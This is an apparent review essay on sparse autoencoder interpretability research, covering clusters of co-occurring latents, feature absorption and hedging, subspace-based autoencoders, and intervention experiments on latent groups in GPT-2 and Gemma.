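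A plausible reason is that a modifier such as "no leading space" can accompany any day, but a token names only one day, so the day latents link to the hub and not to each other. With an ambiguous word, any two readings might both be possible in some text, so every pair of latents fires together somewhere. The layer 18 version of Gemma's "of" cluster also fits, since it is less compositional and slightly less hub-like than the layer 12 version.

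Clarke names the URL cluster as the exception, since it seems to encode position by combination but has no hub and spokes. The shape of a graph also depends on the cut-off for weak links. If one latent in a nearly complete graph has stronger links than the others, a stricter cut-off could leave a hub with spokes. Clarke offered the idea as an imperfect pattern seen in examples, and testing it would require clusters not selected for being easy to interpret.

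### Reading latents singly or in groups

Clarke concluded in October that only some groups can be read one latent at a time. This is compatible with the December post's description of latents as "largely independently interpretable", because Clarke's conclusion is about groups rather than individual latents. In the weekday cluster, seven of the eight latents make sense alone, but the hub will be misunderstood if it is read separately from the others. Neither source gives the number of latents or groups that can be interpreted this way, so "largely" is a judgement based on the examples.

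Most of those examples support the milder conclusion. Each day latent fires on its own day, and the mixtures can be predicted from the "some of" and "all of" labels. Two latents fire for "how" in the sense of manner, but each fires only for that use.

Besides the weekday hub, the clearest counterexample is a cluster for ordinal words in layer 21 of Gemma. Three of its latents appear to represent "first", judging by the text that activates them most strongly. Clarke and colleagues compared these latents' activations across ordinal words and found that only one fired most strongly on "first", while the other two fired about equally on all the ordinals.

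Both misleading labels came from lists of a latent's strongest examples. "First" is far more common than "ninth", so it would fill such a list even for a latent that responds equally to both. Better labels may fix this without making the cluster the unit of interpretation. The cluster helped in finding the label "day of the week without a leading space", but that label describes the weekday hub whatever else is active, so by that standard the hub can be interpreted alone too.

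Some information exists only in the group. No single URL latent gives a character's position, and correctly labeling the seven days still leaves out their order. Bhalla and colleagues argue more generally that when latents divide up a curved shape, only the whole group has geometric meaning, and a latent inspected alone may appear to have a meaning it doesn't have.

Groups of latents can also be used to change a model's behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues grouped co-active latents for concepts, such as countries, and for relations, such as "capital city". Removing a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying a concept group together with a relation group produced answers that reflected both.

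Clarke and colleagues could test their conclusion about labels directly. For each latent in a cluster, they could write one label from its own examples and another after inspecting the whole cluster, then score both by how well they predict the latent's activation on new text. For a fair comparison, the first label would have to draw on weak activations as well as strong ones. If the second label still predicted better, understanding the latent would require looking at its neighbours.

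## Whether the clusters come from the model or from the autoencoder

Latents could fire together because the language model combines features, or because the SAE has too few latents to give every combination its own. Clarke and colleagues at first attribute the compositional clusters mainly to the model's own features. Later they reason that a narrow SAE learns general latents and has to combine them to keep its reconstruction error low. In that case, a cluster "may not reflect composition in the underlying LM at all".

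Their example of the second reading is the cluster for random characters in links, where five latents cover strings of about ten characters. A wider SAE could give each position its own latent, and the cluster would then disappear. But this SAE already has 24,576 latents, the second most in the GPT-2 series, so it has ample room for ten position latents. Because such strings are rare, those latents would reduce the average reconstruction error very little, so training uses the latents for more common text. On that reasoning, an SAE of any realistic width would still have few latents for rare text, and clusters there would be the last to disappear as width increases.

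Clarke and colleagues consider whether ambiguity clusters might instead grow with width. As latents split, more of a word's meanings get their own latents, and a pun or a line of poetry needs several of these at once. Alternatively, a large SAE might have one latent for each ambiguous combination, which would remove the cluster along with any way to weight one meaning against another. The fall in clustering with width is an average over all clusters, so it doesn't test either idea. Testing them would require following the "how" cluster and the link cluster separately across widths, which Clarke and colleagues leave to later work.

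### A loss that hides composition

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* shows the reverse error, in which the network stored separate features but the SAEs learned a latent for each pair. Clarke and colleagues therefore call their compositional clusters surprising, since the training loss should have hidden them.

When Anders and colleagues let the two strengths in each pair vary independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly, so matching strengths were not the cause. They also tried Till's proposed remedy, an extra penalty on latents with similar directions, but it did not help. The network stored its four features as the four arms of a cross, and the four pairs form the same cross turned by 45 degrees. The angles between the arms are the same in both crosses, so a penalty on those angles cannot favour the true features over the pairs.

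If the loss favours one latent per combination, a compositional cluster in a fairly wide SAE is some evidence that the activations themselves have separable parts. The evidence is weaker for the weekday hub, because the L1 penalty does not discourage splitting a day's activation between that day's latent and the hub.

### Absorption and the missing "one"

Even when a model represents two properties separately, the SAE latents for them may not fire together. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" separately, and both are active on every dog. An SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by adding the "animal" direction to its "dog" latent and leaving the "animal" latent off for dogs, which is called feature absorption. The "animal" latent then has an apparently arbitrary exception for dogs, and the two latents no longer co-occur, although the model still represents both properties.

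Clarke and colleagues suspect something like this in a cluster from layer 0 of Gemma. It fires on the number words from "two" to "ten", but not on "one" or on digits. The strength of two of its latents tracks the size of the number. To find out what was missing, they trained a linear probe to detect number words from "one" to "ten" and ranked the SAE's latents by how closely their directions matched the probe's. The cluster's latents were among the top ten, but the best match was a latent outside the cluster that fires most strongly on "one". It rarely fires alongside the cluster's latents, so the clustering method had not overlooked a link.

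Absorption would explain this if the "one" latent had taken over the general number-word direction, but Clarke and colleagues say only that the case may be related to absorption. Another possible explanation is that the shared latents activate more strongly for larger numbers. They would then activate least on "one", and the JumpReLU threshold could set that weak activation to zero. The match with the probe is also weaker evidence if "one" was the most common number word in the probe's training text. A closer test would be to examine the encoder weights of the shared latents. Under absorption, these weights should have a negative component along the "one" direction, which keeps the latents off when "one" appears.

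### Hedging in narrow autoencoders

Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a different fault that gets worse as they get narrower. When an SAE has no latent for a feature, and that feature is correlated with one that has a latent, training mixes some of the missing feature into that latent.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom demonstrated this with an SAE that had a single latent and two perpendicular features of length 1. When the features fired independently, the latent matched the more common one exactly. Then they made the second feature fire only when the first did, as "dog" does with "animal". The latent now pointed mostly along the first feature but included about a quarter as much of the second.

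The reconstruction error alone explains this. Let $p$ be the share of inputs with only the first feature and $q$ the share with both. If the latent's direction tilts by an angle $\theta$ from the first feature towards the second, and the SAE always uses the best activation for that direction, the expected squared error is

$$E(\theta) = p\sin^2\theta + q\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

With no tilt the error is $q$, because the second feature is lost whenever it occurs. A small tilt adds about $p\theta^2$ to the error on inputs with the first feature alone, but removes about $2q\theta$ from the error on inputs with both. For small angles the reduction is always larger than the increase, so some mixing always lowers the total error. The error is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 2q/p$. With $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$, one of the cases Chanin and colleagues plotted, the best tilt is about 17 degrees and the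 error falls from 0.100 to 0.070. For the probabilities in their trained example, 0.2 and 0.05, the formula gives 0.24 parts of the second feature to one of the first, close to what they found.

A stronger sparsity penalty does not stop the first feature's latent from mixing in a second feature that never appears without the first, because the mixing does not make the latent fire more often. If the second feature sometimes appears alone, mixing does cause extra firings, and a strong enough penalty can prevent the mixing. If the two features tend not to appear together, the latent mixes in a negative amount of the second.

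The true features of a real model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and then trained both the enlarged SAE and a copy without the additions further. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new latents cover. The score is how far the old latents' decoder directions moved along the new ones, minus their movement along random directions. They used decoder directions because absorption would change the general latent's encoder weights but not its decoder direction.

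On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with SAE widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging fell steeply as width grew but never reached zero. It was much higher at 4,096 latents and below. A single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to fire on style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

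Both faults matter for the trend that Clarke and colleagues found:

| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Condition | One feature implies the other | Any correlation between features |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Worst in | Wide SAEs | Narrow SAEs |
| Likely effect on co-occurrence | Removes joint firings | Can add joint firings |

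The last row follows from how the two faults work. A narrow SAE might have latents for "dog" and "cat" but none for "animal", with each latent having taken in some of "animal". Both can then fire weakly on text about animals in general, even with no dog or cat present. In a wide SAE, absorption reduces co-occurrence by switching off a general latent that should have fired with a specific one. Together, the two faults could make co-occurrence fall with width even if the latents came no closer to the model's features. How much of the observed fall they explain is unknown, because Chanin and colleagues trained their own SAEs and did not examine these clusters. The activation threshold of 1.5 would also have removed some of the weak joint firings in GPT-2.

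Clarke and colleagues point out that a compositional code can be easier to interpret than a long list of specific latents, which might be an advantage of small SAEs. Hedging also weakens this suggestion, because the advantage depends on each general latent standing for one property. If most red things in the training text are also round, a small SAE's "red" latent may contain some "round", and its label will be misleading for a red square. The suggestion is most plausible for properties that vary independently, since the one-latent SAE did not mix them.

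No SAE width avoids both absorption and hedging. Matryoshka SAEs, which train each of several nested groups of latents to reconstruct the input on its own, reduce absorption, but their small inner groups show more hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that giving the inner groups less weight improved several benchmark scores, though they do not expect one setting to balance the two problems for every feature.

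### When one direction is not enough

The comparison so far has assumed that each feature is a single direction. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue that if a feature needs several dimensions, an ordinary SAE will break it into pieces, and more so when few latents may fire at once.

Consider a feature whose values fill a circle. Two perpendicular directions reconstruct every point exactly, provided both can be active together. If only one can be active, each direction has to cover its own slice. Keeping the error below 10% of the radius takes 16 directions, and keeping it below 1% takes 158. (An SAE whose activations cannot be negative needs twice as many in each case, including four instead of two for the exact solution.) For a feature with $d$ dimensions and length $t$, of which at most $k < d$ directions can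 be active, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number of directions $N$ needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. They also prove that an L1 penalty favours extra directions even when the existing ones already reconstruct everything, which is the "red circle" saving again.

Less co-occurrence could therefore mean more fragmentation. In a test on synthetic data, Dalili and Mahdavi cut the number of active latents from 64 to 32. The number of latents that made up most of a 16-dimensional feature's reconstruction rose from about 32 to about 647, while a four-dimensional feature still needed about eight. The reconstruction also got worse. The Gemma "of" cluster had more distinct categories in the SAE with fewer active latents. Those categories may be cleaner units, but this test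 suggests they may instead be slices of one graded quantity.

The proof assumes that the feature's values fill a continuous patch of directions, which may not hold for weekdays. If models treat days as separate states, as Gupta and colleagues found in Llama, seven directions are enough to represent them, however small the permitted error. In that case, the argument applies better to amounts and positions than to days.

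Dalili and Mahdavi replace single latents with small groups, each with its own subspace, and limit the number of active groups. On GPT-2 Small they compared 4,096 groups of six directions with ordinary SAEs of the same total size. For each of ten families, such as weekdays, countries and colours, they picked the one group, or up to six latents, that best detected the family, and trained a classifier to tell which member was present. The classifier was right 86.2% of the time with a group and 68.9% with the best ordinary SAE. The groups reconstructed the activations slightly less well and were harder to describe, with written descriptions predicting their activity at 83.2% accuracy, against 86.3–88.4% for the ordinary SAEs.

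### Testing groups by intervention

At any single autoencoder width, latents can fire together either because the model combines the features they represent or because the autoencoder has too few latents, so activations alone won't distinguish the two explanations. Changing a cluster's activations and observing the model's output would at least show whether the model uses what the cluster encodes. Clarke and colleagues had hoped to run such tests but report none. Other researchers have intervened on groups of latents, but not on these clusters.

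The most favourable results are in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. Deng and colleagues linked latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B when their activations correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. They then suppressed the group for one country and amplified the group for another, to see whether the model would answer about the second. They did the same for the fact requested, such as capital or currency, and for both together. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with only the single most influential latent for each:

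| What the intervention changes | Success with groups | Success with single latents |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Fact requested | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

The groups did better, but they also contained more latents, spread over many layers. A fairer comparison would use the same number of influential latents that do not fire together. An earlier project compared linked latents with unlinked ones and found no clear difference. Deng and colleagues also chose and merged groups partly by hand. Their method worked much less well on tasks that change a verb, for example into a synonym or the past tense. On those tasks, replacing the verb succeeded 48% of the time, and changing the requested operation succeeded 23% of the time. Removing the verb groups also cut accuracy on country facts from 100% to 73%, so those groups were not specific to verbs.

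A group linked across layers differs from a cluster in one SAE, because a property that stays in the residual stream will activate a matching latent at each layer, and those latents will correlate without composing anything. Dalili and Mahdavi tested groups within a single layer of Mistral 7B. Removing the subspace of their weekday group lowered the probability of a weekday name from 90.0% to 45.2%, while removing control subspaces left it at 88% or more. The model evidently uses that subspace, but their training method builds groups in, so the result does not show that grouping an ordinary SAE's latents by co-occurrence would find it.

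Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether intervening on one latent leaves other concepts unchanged. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area to control how strongly two of these concepts were correlated in the SAE's training data. Most latents tracked only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, and simple classifiers kept improving until they had at least ten latents. Amplifying the most influential latent for one concept also shifted unrelated concepts. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, mean selectivity was 0.25, which means that the unwanted shifts, summed over all unrelated concept values, are four times the intended shift. Raising the correlation in the training data from 0.1 to 0.9 did not change selectivity.

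This counts against treating latents as independent controls, even when each has an accurate label, but it doesn't show that groups would be better controls. Mueller and colleagues found that amplifying two latents at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. If that also held within a cluster, the effect of changing the whole cluster could be predicted from the effects of changing each latent separately. But they tested pairs of latents for different concepts, not latents that tend to fire together.

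A fixed group of latents may also not stay active together when the context changes. Bolik and colleagues found that adding an adjective switches off many of a noun's latents. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the model's computation, usually on the noun itself. At the point of loss, most of these were close to zero rather than strongly suppressed. Absorption does not seem to be the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, showed the same broad trends. In synthetic data built from features that simply add up, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the original latents active. So either real activations are not simple sums of features, or real SAEs are not wide enough to keep the original latents active.

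### Subspaces found without an autoencoder

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, avoid the question by looking for groups directly in the model's activations, without training an SAE. Their method rotates the activation space and divides it into perpendicular subspaces. It adjusts the rotation so that, within each subspace, every activation lies as close as possible to its nearest neighbour, and merges subspaces that still carry much information about each other. In GPT-2 Small, separate subspaces encoded the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic.

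Huang and Hahn tested the subspaces on five pieces of information that earlier work had located in GPT-2 Small, such as the identity of the previous token. They replaced the value of one subspace at a time with its value from a different text and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces, on a scale where 0 means evenly spread and values near 1 mean almost all in one. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for a baseline called "Feature" and 0.21 for a random division. Before adjusting for the subspaces' size or variance, "Feature" scored higher on two of the five tests. The figures for their method come from its best settings.

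The "Feature" baseline uses an SAE but not the clusters from the post, so its lower score is not evidence against co-occurrence clusters. Huang and Hahn built the baseline by grouping latents with a method adapted from Engels and colleagues, who grouped latents with similar directions. Huang and Hahn cite Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom only as related work, among studies that found interpretable subspaces for days, months and years and studies that traced such subspaces to dependence between features.

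Huang and Hahn's theory raises a difficulty for the clusters of co-occurring latents. They argue that a model can safely store features in overlapping directions if the features are mutually exclusive, as the seven days are, but that features that often occur together interfere unless their directions are perpendicular. A natural subspace would then hold mutually exclusive features, and latents that fire together would tend to belong to different subspaces. In the weekday cluster, the seven days would share one subspace, and the missing leading space would belong to another.

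Both teams studied GPT-2 Small, so one could compare their results. If the learned directions of a cluster's latents fell mostly within one of Huang and Hahn's subspaces at the same layer, it would be hard to attribute the cluster to the SAE alone. If they were scattered over many subspaces, the cluster might still reflect properties that the model combines, but it would be a poor candidate for a single unit.
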